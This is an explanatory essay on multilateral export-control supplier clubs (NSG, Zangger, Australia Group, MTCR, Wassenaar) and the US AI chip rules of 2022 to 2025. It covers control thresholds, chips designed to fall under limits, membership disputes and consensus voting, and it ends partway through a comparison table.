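# Supplier clubs and tiered access, from the Nuclear Suppliers Group to AI chips

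## What supplier clubs are and how the main ones began

A supplier club is a group of states whose industries make a dangerous technology, or could, and that agree on common rules for exporting it. The main clubs today cover nuclear equipment; missiles; chemical and biological materials; and conventional arms and the civilian goods that help make them. None has its own treaty, so the rules rest on the members' promises to one another. In January 2025 the United States, acting alone rather than through a club, issued related rules for the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, which sorted the world's countries into three groups with different access.

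The members of a supplier club first agree on guidelines, which are export rules that bind them politically but not legally. They attach a control list, which names the items whose export needs government permission. Each member then writes the guidelines and the list into its own law, which exporters must obey. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the largest of the clubs, has no mechanism for limiting supply and never votes on licence applications.

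The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls the states in it "participating governments" rather than "members" because no treaty created the group. Other clubs use "partners" or "participating states". These differences matter little, so "member" here means any state that a club has admitted. An adherent is a state that follows a club's rules without belonging to it, and so has no vote. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, has counted Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents.

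### How an export licence works

Suppose a company in a member state wants to sell a turboexpander, a machine that chills gas by letting it expand through a turbine. Ordinary gas plants use these machines, but a plant that makes heavy water can use them too. Heavy water allows some reactors to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The turboexpander is therefore a dual-use item, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses.

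The company first compares the machine's specifications with its country's control list. Entries on the nuclear dual-use list are narrow and technical, so one model may need a licence while a less capable one does not. National lists can also differ for a time after the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes a change. In 2025 the group revised its entry for turboexpanders, partly by adding helium to the gases it covers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites worldwide, published the revised list on 21 April 2026. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), each government can act on the club's yearly notice or wait for the IAEA's publication, which comes every three years. A helium turboexpander could therefore need a licence in one member state months before it needed one in another.

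In 2004 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a "catch-all" provision, under which national law should require a licence for any unlisted item that may be meant for a nuclear explosive programme.

If the machine needs a licence, the company applies to its national licensing authority. In the United States this is usually the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Procedures differ between countries, but officials generally want to know who the buyer is and what they will use the machine for. They also consider the risk of diversion, which means the machine passing to an unauthorised user or country.

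Officials must also check whether another member has already refused a similar sale. Members notify each other of their refusals, and a government that has received such a notice must consult the government that sent it before approving a similar sale. The missile regime calls this the "no-undercut" policy. Without it, an order refused by one government would go to another country's industry. After consulting, the second government still makes its own decision. It either issues the licence, perhaps with conditions, or refuses it and notifies the other members.

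Sales of equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, are subject to stricter conditions. The buyer's government must give a formal assurance of peaceful use and promise not to pass the equipment on without the seller's consent. It must also accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state

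The safeguards condition goes back to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a device since.

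Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.

Article III, on verification, requires non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. The article's second paragraph, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material concerned. This includes countries that never joined the treaty, but for them the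 paragraph requires safeguards only on the material involved in the sale, so the rest of their nuclear industry can remain closed to inspectors.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those that can share equipment, materials and knowledge to do so. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) presents the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an attempt to prevent proliferation while honouring this article. Exporters have a duty to help other parties with civil nuclear power, but also to take some care that their help isn't used to build a bomb. The treaty gives little guidance on where one duty ends and the other begins.

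### CoCom and the first nuclear club

Agreements among suppliers are older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Early in the Cold War, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Any member could block another's sale. The nuclear clubs, by contrast, were meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, a goal the United States and the Soviet Union shared.

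The first supplier club began because Article III of the treaty doesn't define equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. A government that read the phrase strictly would lose orders to one that read it loosely. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on what it meant. The Zangger Committee's *History* says they aimed to meet the treaty's requirements "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

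In 1972 they agreed on two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. An exporter could sell the listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state on three conditions: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to another such state unless that state also accepted safeguards. The memoranda became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The members adopted the rules by exchanging notes, each declaring that it would apply them through its own export law. Most later clubs work in much the same way.

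### India's test and the London meetings

American officials could see two weaknesses in the committee before anything went wrong. Its list covered material and equipment but left out technology, such as the know-how for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, was not a member. *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235*, a report by the US National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee dated 25 March 1974, proposed talks with other suppliers on both enrichment and reprocessing technology.

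Two months later India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. The historian William Burr reconstructs what came next from declassified American files in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Kissinger, then Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. He chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference.

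Commercial concerns recur throughout these files. The March report warned that suppliers might ignore the Zangger rules if they feared that France would undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and American officials thought Japan was also unlikely to join without France. Meanwhile, West Germany was negotiating a large nuclear sale to Brazil on terms that Washington considered too loose. Kissinger's advisers planned to argue to France that its own investment in enrichment would lose value if enrichment plants spread. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger in October 1975 of "crass business interests" that saw proliferation as insoluble and so wanted to get on with selling.

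France also had political worries. Its diplomats did not want to be outvoted, or to join what might look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves, a charge the clubs have faced ever since. They asked for agreement by consensus, confidential meetings, and a promise that no decision would affect contracts France had already signed. Kissinger gave all three assurances in April 1975, and the seven suppliers met in London on April 25: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The group's early nickname, the London Club, came from the meeting place.

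French officials had predicted that the suppliers would settle on the least common denominator, and the chief American negotiator, George Vest, agreed that such talks usually ended that way. The hardest argument was over full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all nuclear material in the buyer's country, not only its imports. Canada wanted them, but France refused because it thought they would impose the Non-Proliferation Treaty on countries that had rejected it, and the United States would not risk losing France as a member over the issue. The guidelines that the seven suppliers settled in November 1975 therefore required safeguards on the exported items and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Vest thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon on its own.

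Burr's evidence comes almost entirely from the American side. France has closed its nuclear files to researchers indefinitely, so French motives appear mainly as American diplomats recorded them. The record of the bargain itself is firmer because Kissinger put the assurances in a letter. France's participation made the group possible, and in return the group agreed to decide by consensus, a rule it still keeps.

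Seven more countries from both sides of the Cold War joined in 1976, and by April 1977 fifteen supplier states were meeting in London, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting, April 28-29, 1977* (1977). That September they agreed to let the IAEA publish the guidelines, partly to calm developing countries' fears of a "secret cartel", and the text became public in February 1978. The meetings then stopped because the members could not agree on what to do next. Full-scope safeguards were again among the disputes.

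Regular meetings resumed only in 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Iraq, a party to the treaty, had bought dual-use goods that the 1978 guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. British officials had already come across this gap in 1978 and 1979, when they caught the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that gas centrifuges need for enriching uranium. In 1992 the group adopted a second set of guidelines, with a dual-use list.

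### Chemicals, missiles and conventional arms

The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, first met in June 1985, after UN investigators had found that Iraq was using chemical weapons and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade (Australia Group, *History*). It began with 15 countries. In June 2026 its members were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group 2026).

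The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. They reasoned that a state with a nuclear warhead is far more dangerous if it also has a missile to carry it, so they aimed to restrict the sale of missiles and their parts. In 1992 the members extended this aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the nuclear clubs, which had the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the regime was not backed by a treaty, and it has no inspectors. When one member doubts another's conduct, the two governments discuss it directly.

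CoCom, meanwhile, had lost its purpose with the end of the Cold War. In November 1993 its 17 members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. In 1995 they brought Russia and four former Soviet allies or their successor states into the talks, though CoCom had been created to deny these countries strategic goods. That December the negotiators agreed to set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where they met. A first plenary in April 1996 broke off without consensus, and the 33 founding states settled the arrangement's terms that July.

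The Wassenaar Arrangement is much looser than the club it replaced. It is officially not directed against any state or group of states, and each member alone decides whether to sell or refuse. Every six months, members report the arms they have transferred to countries outside the club, along with their sales and refusals of certain dual-use goods. These reports are meant to help governments notice a dangerous build-up of arms in time.

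All five clubs have grown since they began, as their own figures show.

| Club | Items | First met or founded | Original members | Members now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Nuclear material and equipment | 1971 | 15 | 39 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear items, nuclear technology and related dual-use items | 1975 | 7 | 48 |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological items | 1985 | 15 | 42 and the EU |
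| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | 1987 | 7 | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 1996 | 33 | 42 |

Even the largest club has admitted only about a quarter of the world's states. The clubs' memberships overlap heavily, with some notable differences. Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar, while China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India, whose nuclear test led to the creation of that group, is now in the missile regime and Wassenaar but still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

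Anyone designing or judging a regime of this kind must first decide which items to control and how capable an item must be before the rules apply. The next questions are who can join, whether a single member can block a decision, what buyers must accept that members escape, and when a favoured outsider should get an exception. The American chip rules raise these questions again for a technology that changes much faster than reactors do. With chips, there is also the question of why Washington sorted countries into tiers in 2025 and what replaced the tiers after it dropped them. In every case, it is harder to say whether the controls slow the spread of the technology at all and whether rules that treat states so unequally can be justified.

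## Choosing what to control and where to set the threshold

A control list can cover only items made for a weapon or a sensitive industry, or it can also cover ordinary goods that a weapons programme might use. A narrow list is easy to run because few companies make the items and a buyer cannot easily claim an innocent purpose. But it does not stop a buyer from importing general-purpose machines and building the sensitive equipment at home. A dual-use list can cover those machines, but it also requires licences for many sales to harmless customers. It therefore depends on thresholds, the technical figures above which an item needs a licence.

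The wording of an entry can widen or narrow it as much as a numerical threshold can. The *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), defines several phrases that do this. "Specially designed" for a missile covers only an item with no other use. "Designed or modified" also covers an item that has other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump that could move corrosive liquids in a factory. "Usable in" covers anything that would work in a missile, whatever its maker intended, including any memory circuit built to military specification.

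### The nuclear trigger list and the dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its trigger list narrow. By its own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a new entry must meet the Non-Proliferation Treaty's test of being "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium or enriched uranium. The entries are illustrative, so officials must sometimes judge what a piece of equipment was designed to do. The dual-use list, by contrast, is definitive and covers only items that are both "significant" and "controllable". A common industrial part could matter a great deal to a bomb programme but not be controllable because too many factories make it.

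The inverters that Pakistan sought in the 1970s show why the group needed both lists. Inverters drive lifts and many other electric machines, but only those with an unusually high operating frequency suit a uranium centrifuge. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, quotes a British official as saying in January 1979 that treating every export as suspect would "seriously penalize British exports", but that accepting any reasonable explanation from the buyer risked diversion. A colleague at the Department of Trade had reluctantly accepted controls on inverters, assuming that Britain would refuse a licence only if the goods could be used with centrifuges and probably would be. Britain then asked five other countries that made inverters to control them too, and listed six more that might be able to make them.

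A frequency threshold removes much of this difficulty. The group's dual-use list now covers inverters that run at 600 hertz or more and meet conditions on power and stability. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz, so most ordinary industrial drives run well below the threshold.

In 1981, before the group adopted that list in 1992, Britain tried to control centrifuge components through the Zangger Committee, but the committee could deal only with items designed for nuclear use. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's purchases, a working group of the Nuclear Suppliers Group drafted the dual-use rules in four meetings over nine months. Its chairman, Carlton Thorne, later said that Iraq had produced the support for a quick agreement but had not revealed the problem. But according to Stewart, the British Ministry of Defence feared that the rules might make it harder to buy parts for Britain's own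 nuclear weapons.

The 27 member countries reached agreement that year, ministers told the British parliament (Hansard, 1992). VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts about 65 items on the first list. In an account published by the IAEA, the group says that members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, but it gives no totals. If this is right, most of the licensing work concerns sales that governments approve.

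### Why the missile line is 300 km and 500 kg

The MTCR divides its list into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their major subsystems, and the facilities that produce them. Members do not export the production facilities at all. They apply a presumption of denial to the other Category I items, meaning that they refuse an export unless there are strong reasons to approve it. Category II covers the rest of the list, and members decide on those items case by case.

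The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds, a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, came from estimates of what a nuclear attack would require. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that 500 kg is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought a nuclear war likely (quoted in Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*).

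A missile can fly further with a lighter warhead, so the MTCR tells governments to take account of the trade-off between range and payload. Otherwise a seller could quote the range with a very heavy warhead and leave the buyer to fit a lighter one.

Suppose a company advertises a missile that carries an 800 kg warhead 280 km. It weighs 3,800 kg at launch, of which 2,300 kg is propellant, so it weighs 1,500 kg when the propellant runs out. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, range grows with the square of the missile's speed at that moment. That speed grows with the natural logarithm of the launch mass divided by the final mass.

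- With the 800 kg warhead, the logarithm of 3,800 ÷ 1,500 is 0.93.
- With a 500 kg warhead, the launch mass falls to 3,500 kg and the final mass to 1,200 kg. The logarithm of 3,500 ÷ 1,200 is 1.07.
- The new range is 280 km × (1.07 ÷ 0.93)², or about 370 km.

The missile therefore belongs in Category I, despite its advertised range. The assumed propellant mass makes little difference, because any figure from 2,000 to 2,600 kg gives a range between about 360 and 390 km.

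China's M-11 raised this question in practice. CSIS's *DF-11* lists the missile, known in China as the DF-11, with a launch weight of 3,800 kg, a range of 280 to 300 km and a warhead of 500 to 800 kg. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DF-11*, China had the MTCR in mind when it exported a version to Pakistan with a range of at most 295 km, carrying 500 kg "or perhaps 800 kg". The category depends on which weight is correct, because a missile that flies 295 km with 500 kg falls just short of Category I, while one that flies as far with 800 kg is well inside it.

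The United States imposed sanctions on China in August 1993 for selling M-11 components to Pakistan (Wolfsthal 1994, *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*). It agreed to lift them in October 1994 in return for China's promise not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. Secretary of State Warren Christopher explained that China now accepted the regime's approach, which is based on what a missile could do rather than how its maker describes it (Scherr 1994, *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*).

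Applying this test takes design data that outsiders may lack. An analysis from the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, applied it to a planned American missile-defence interceptor by modelling it with a 500 kg payload in place of its light kill vehicle. The manufacturer had not published some of the interceptor's characteristics, so the calculation rested partly on educated guesses. Members also lacked a common method for the regime's first fifteen years. They did not define "range" and "payload" until a 2002 meeting in Warsaw, according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*. Range now means the distance a system can fly on its best trajectory with full tanks, even if its data link would limit it to less. For a drone, it means the distance of a one-way flight.

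The 500 kg figure suited nuclear weapons only. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological agents, which can weigh much less. So in 1992 and 1993 the members began to require licences for any missile with a range of 300 km, whatever its payload. They also extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size if a government judges that the buyer intends them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

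### Computer limits that ordinary products overtook

The weight of a crude nuclear bomb has changed little since 1987, but computer speeds that were once exceptional soon become ordinary. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to military buyers in about fifty countries. Three years later Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users, was so fast that Apple built an advertisement around the export limits. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million.

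It changed the unit in 2006. The new measure counts floating-point calculations, weights them by type of processor and is given in weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second. The first limit was 0.75. By 2023 it was 29 and about to rise to 70, according to a comment summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

These increases spared governments from licensing office equipment. A weapons designer could do the same calculations with a given computer in 2002 as in 1996, but by 2002 so many companies sold such machines that controls could no longer keep them from a determined buyer.

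### Measuring an AI chip

American officials chose to control chips because training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) noted that the basic designs of AI models are often public or open to reverse engineering. Chips, by contrast, are physical goods that an exporter has to ship. The rule also extended controls to the weights of some models, the numbers a model learns in training.

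The computer limit adds up the performance of all the processors in a machine, while the chip rules look at a single chip. Their main measure since October 2023 has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

The 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. In practice, one can take the speed on the maker's data sheet and multiply it by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

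1,979 × 8 = 15,832

On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for calculations that skip zeros, but TPP excludes that figure.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. Only dies made with modern non-planar transistors count. The H100's die measures 814 mm²:

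15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP and density are each a little more than three times the limits of 4,800 and 5.92.

Officials added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a company cut the H100's design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would need licences. If the company cut it into ten, each chip would score 1,583 and escape the controls, though the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips. A chip of about 811 mm² that scores exactly 4,800 has a density of 5.92, so the two tests nearly coincide for the largest chips, and the density test matters mostly for smaller ones.

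A second group covers less powerful data-centre chips. These have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. In both cases the density must be below 5.92. When the rule came out, an exporter could send these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, unless officials objected. Like the missile regime's two categories, the two groups reserve the strictest treatment for the most capable items.

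### Chips designed to fit under the line

The first chip rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), required a licence for China only if a chip both reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

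A year after the first rule, officials acknowledged that chips it didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. They dropped the link-speed test and added a density test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then produced the H20 for China. The H20 has a die the same size as the H100's but much less computing power, and it falls just short of each limit for the second group. The table applies both rules to Nvidia's figures.

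| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | To China under the 2022 rule | To China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 64 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Free | Notice to BIS |
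| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 64 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Not yet on sale | Free |

Companies will always design products that fall just below a published limit. This is harmless if those products are much less useful for the purpose that worries the government. The A800 and H800 failed that test because their slower link made them only slightly less useful. The H20 is harder to judge. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so it is far worse for training a large model. But it can read its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and applied the same requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which TPP measures. The 2026 policy on sales of the H200, a later chip, to China limits memory speed as well as TPP.

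### Revision and the capture of common goods

Frequent revision is another sign that a threshold does not fit its purpose. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the 2023 rule, including a wrong cross-reference. That December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips rely on to the controls. In January 2025, a day after publishing its rule on AI diffusion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued another rule with a new note to the main chip entry. By mid-February the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had corrected that entry. Counting the original, the agency had issued seven rules or corrections on chips in less than two and a half years.

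Some revision is unavoidable with a technology that changes this fast, and waiting may be worse. Officials defended the speed of the 2022 rule by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Still, each change takes exporters time to adjust to, and a hurried rule can be hard to apply. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. Others could not work out a chip's score because the rule had not defined an "operation", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced TPP partly in response. TPP has lasted longer than the rules around it. BIS used it in January 2025 to limit how much computing power each country could buy. In August 2026 applicants for licences still had to state the combined TPP of the chips they wanted to export, according to the copy of the regulations kept by CustomsMobile.

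A threshold can also be low enough to cover ordinary consumer products. Alongside its main limit, the 2022 rule created a lightly controlled entry for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Apple had advertised 11 trillion for the AI section of an iPhone chip in 2020. In 2023, officials made the entry eligible for a licence exception for consumer communication devices.

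Changes to the main limit the same year caught another consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had fallen outside the 2022 rule because its link to other chips was slow. Without the link-speed test, its TPP of 5,285 put it over the limit. Officials had expected such cases, so they exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800, and let exporters of faster ones give notice instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card that scores 4,707.

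The missile threshold has lasted much longer, but drones have strained it too. Many large surveillance drones can carry 500 kg for 300 km, although nobody would choose such a slow aircraft to deliver a nuclear weapon. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued in the New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the benchmark "has not fared well in recent years" for this reason. He was defending a policy that also helped American drone makers. In July 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II. It kept the 300 km and 500 kg figures and used speed to separate slow drones from faster systems such as cruise missiles.

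## Choosing who belongs and who can block a decision

The United States reclassified slow drones on its own in 2020 because the other members of the missile regime would not all agree to the change. Every supplier club today decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Before admitting a state, members therefore have to weigh what it could sell if it stayed outside against what it could block once inside.

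### Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group settled their admission procedure in Lucerne in 1993. All members must agree to invite a new state, and the state must accept both sets of guidelines in full, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members also consider the group's published list of factors. A candidate should be able to supply listed items or have them pass through its territory. It should follow the guidelines and have an export control system based in law. It should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of five regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, or an equivalent agreement, and comply with it fully.

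These are factors to consider, not fixed conditions, so the members could admit a state outside the treaty if they all agreed. Even a state that satisfies every factor has no right to join.

A government can also become an adherent by writing to the head of the IAEA and promising to apply the guidelines. The group's chair then keeps it informed of changes. Unlike adherents, members can attend the meetings, see the confidential information that members share and block decisions. The group can therefore get much of the benefit of a supplier's restraint without giving that supplier a veto.

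### India and Pakistan apply

India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty, wanted full membership. In 2010 the United States promised to support India's entry in stages into the four main clubs and to encourage changes in their membership criteria. In May 2011, American officials sent the members a "Food for Thought" paper on India's case, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

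A 2011 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, proposed that the group instead set fourteen conditions for any applicant outside the treaty. It conceded that some existing members might not meet them all, but argued that the group could fairly ask more of states that did not accept full-scope safeguards. It also argued that common conditions would avoid favouring India over others in the same position.

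By February 2016, the members had not settled on either approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reported that some wanted India in the group for national or geostrategic reasons as well as for its effect on nuclear exports. Others wanted to decide without pressure from India and its supporters on their relations with those countries.

India applied that May, and Pakistan followed about a week later, on 19 May. These were the first applications from states outside the treaty, according to India Writes, an Indian news site. The members met in Seoul in June and admitted neither.

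China had joined the group in 2004 and could therefore block India. It wanted the members to agree on criteria for all states outside the treaty before considering any one applicant. This would have put Pakistan, a close partner of China, on the same footing as India. Other members also wanted common criteria. According to an article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, twelve or more members were commonly believed to support such an approach.

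South Korea, which held the chair, asked the previous chairman, Rafael Grossi, to look for a compromise. In December 2016 Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who later became head of the IAEA, circulated a two-page draft listing nine commitments for applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Applicants would use safeguarded material only for peaceful purposes and keep imports from members out of uninspected facilities, according to the International Business Times. They would also promise not to test nuclear weapons and describe their plans regarding the treaty banning such tests.

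Under the draft, an applicant would also reach an understanding not to block another non-treaty state from joining, so that whichever country entered first would not shut out the other. But even as a member, Pakistan could not have bought reactors unless the other members waived their rule on full-scope safeguards for it, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. India had received such a waiver in 2008. The draft's promise covered only membership, so India could have entered first and then blocked Pakistan's waiver.

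Critics objected to the draft for opposite reasons. The Wire, an Indian news site, thought India would find the promise not to test difficult. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, replied that India had to promise nothing beyond what it had accepted in 2008. A commentator in Pakistan's Express Tribune used Kimball's point to argue that the formula was biased towards India. By late December the effort appeared to have failed because several important members opposed it on principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*.

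China then moved from vague reluctance to what looked like a categorical refusal to admit India, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Ten years after India and Pakistan applied, neither is among the group's 48 members. The deadlock has hurt India less than Pakistan because the 2008 waiver lets members sell nuclear goods to India anyway.

### The missile regime admits India but not China

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the same month as the Seoul meeting. China had no vote in the missile regime, and the regime had no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that members could expect India to sign first. India has since joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, where China also has no vote.

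China applied to the missile regime in 2004, ten years after it promised the United States that it would limit its missile exports. Its application stalled, as did its applications to the Australia Group and Wassenaar. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in June 2026 that members were still concerned about China's record on proliferation. China then lost interest in joining.

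Bromley and Maletta suggest that members might now review those applications. China has built its own export controls, which go far beyond the clubs' lists, and since 2023 it has used controls on critical minerals to retaliate against the United States and put pressure on Japan. Bromley and Maletta think small steps towards including China might encourage it to move back towards the common lists, though they call this highly challenging at present. But once admitted, China could block changes in three more clubs. To admit it, members would have to believe that its restraint was worth more than the controls it might later block.

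### What a veto can stop

A consensus rule preserves the status quo, so its effect depends on what happens by default when members disagree. In CoCom, one member could block another's sale. A Wassenaar member cannot do that, but it can block a new control, because all members must agree to change the control list.

CoCom's rule kept its members from competing for orders that any of them thought dangerous, but it also gave each government power over the others' trade. Without their common adversary, the members would have had much less reason to accept this. Wassenaar included that former adversary, and it is hard to imagine Russia and the United States giving each other a veto over their arms sales.

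The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot stop a sale either, even one that breaks its rules. After the Cold War, Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and China exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had the full-scope safeguards that the guidelines required. Other members could object, but the exporter decided whether to go ahead.

Consensus becomes harder to reach as a club grows. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each member:

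- With 7 members, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first year, it is 0.98⁷, or about 87 per cent.
- With 48 members, as now, it is 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38 per cent.

Allies often oppose the same things, so their objections are not independent. This makes agreement more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but one determined opponent can still block a proposal that everyone else supports.

Majority voting would remove that problem, but a government that lost a vote could decline to put the result into its own law, and an important exporter might refuse to join at all, as France might have done in 1975. Consensus also protects existing controls, since a member that dislikes an entry cannot remove it alone.

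### Denial notices and the no-undercut rule

Members of most clubs cannot veto each other's sales, so they rely on denial notices and the no-undercut rule. A member that refuses a sale reports the refusal to the others in a denial notice. Under the no-undercut rule, the other members must then consult before approving a similar sale.

Suppose Germany refuses to sell high-frequency inverters to a trading company because it suspects they will end up in a centrifuge plant. The company then approaches a manufacturer in Italy. When the Italian authorities consult Germany, German officials can explain their suspicion, perhaps with intelligence they would not put in a written notice.

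The Nuclear Suppliers Group applies this system to its dual-use list. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group also expect members to consult first. Wassenaar requires only notice after approval. Under its 1996 founding document, a member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another member's refusal must tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. The government that refused may therefore learn of the sale too late to argue against it.

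| Club | Can one member stop another's sale? | Can one member stop a list change? | What must a member do if another has refused a similar sale? |
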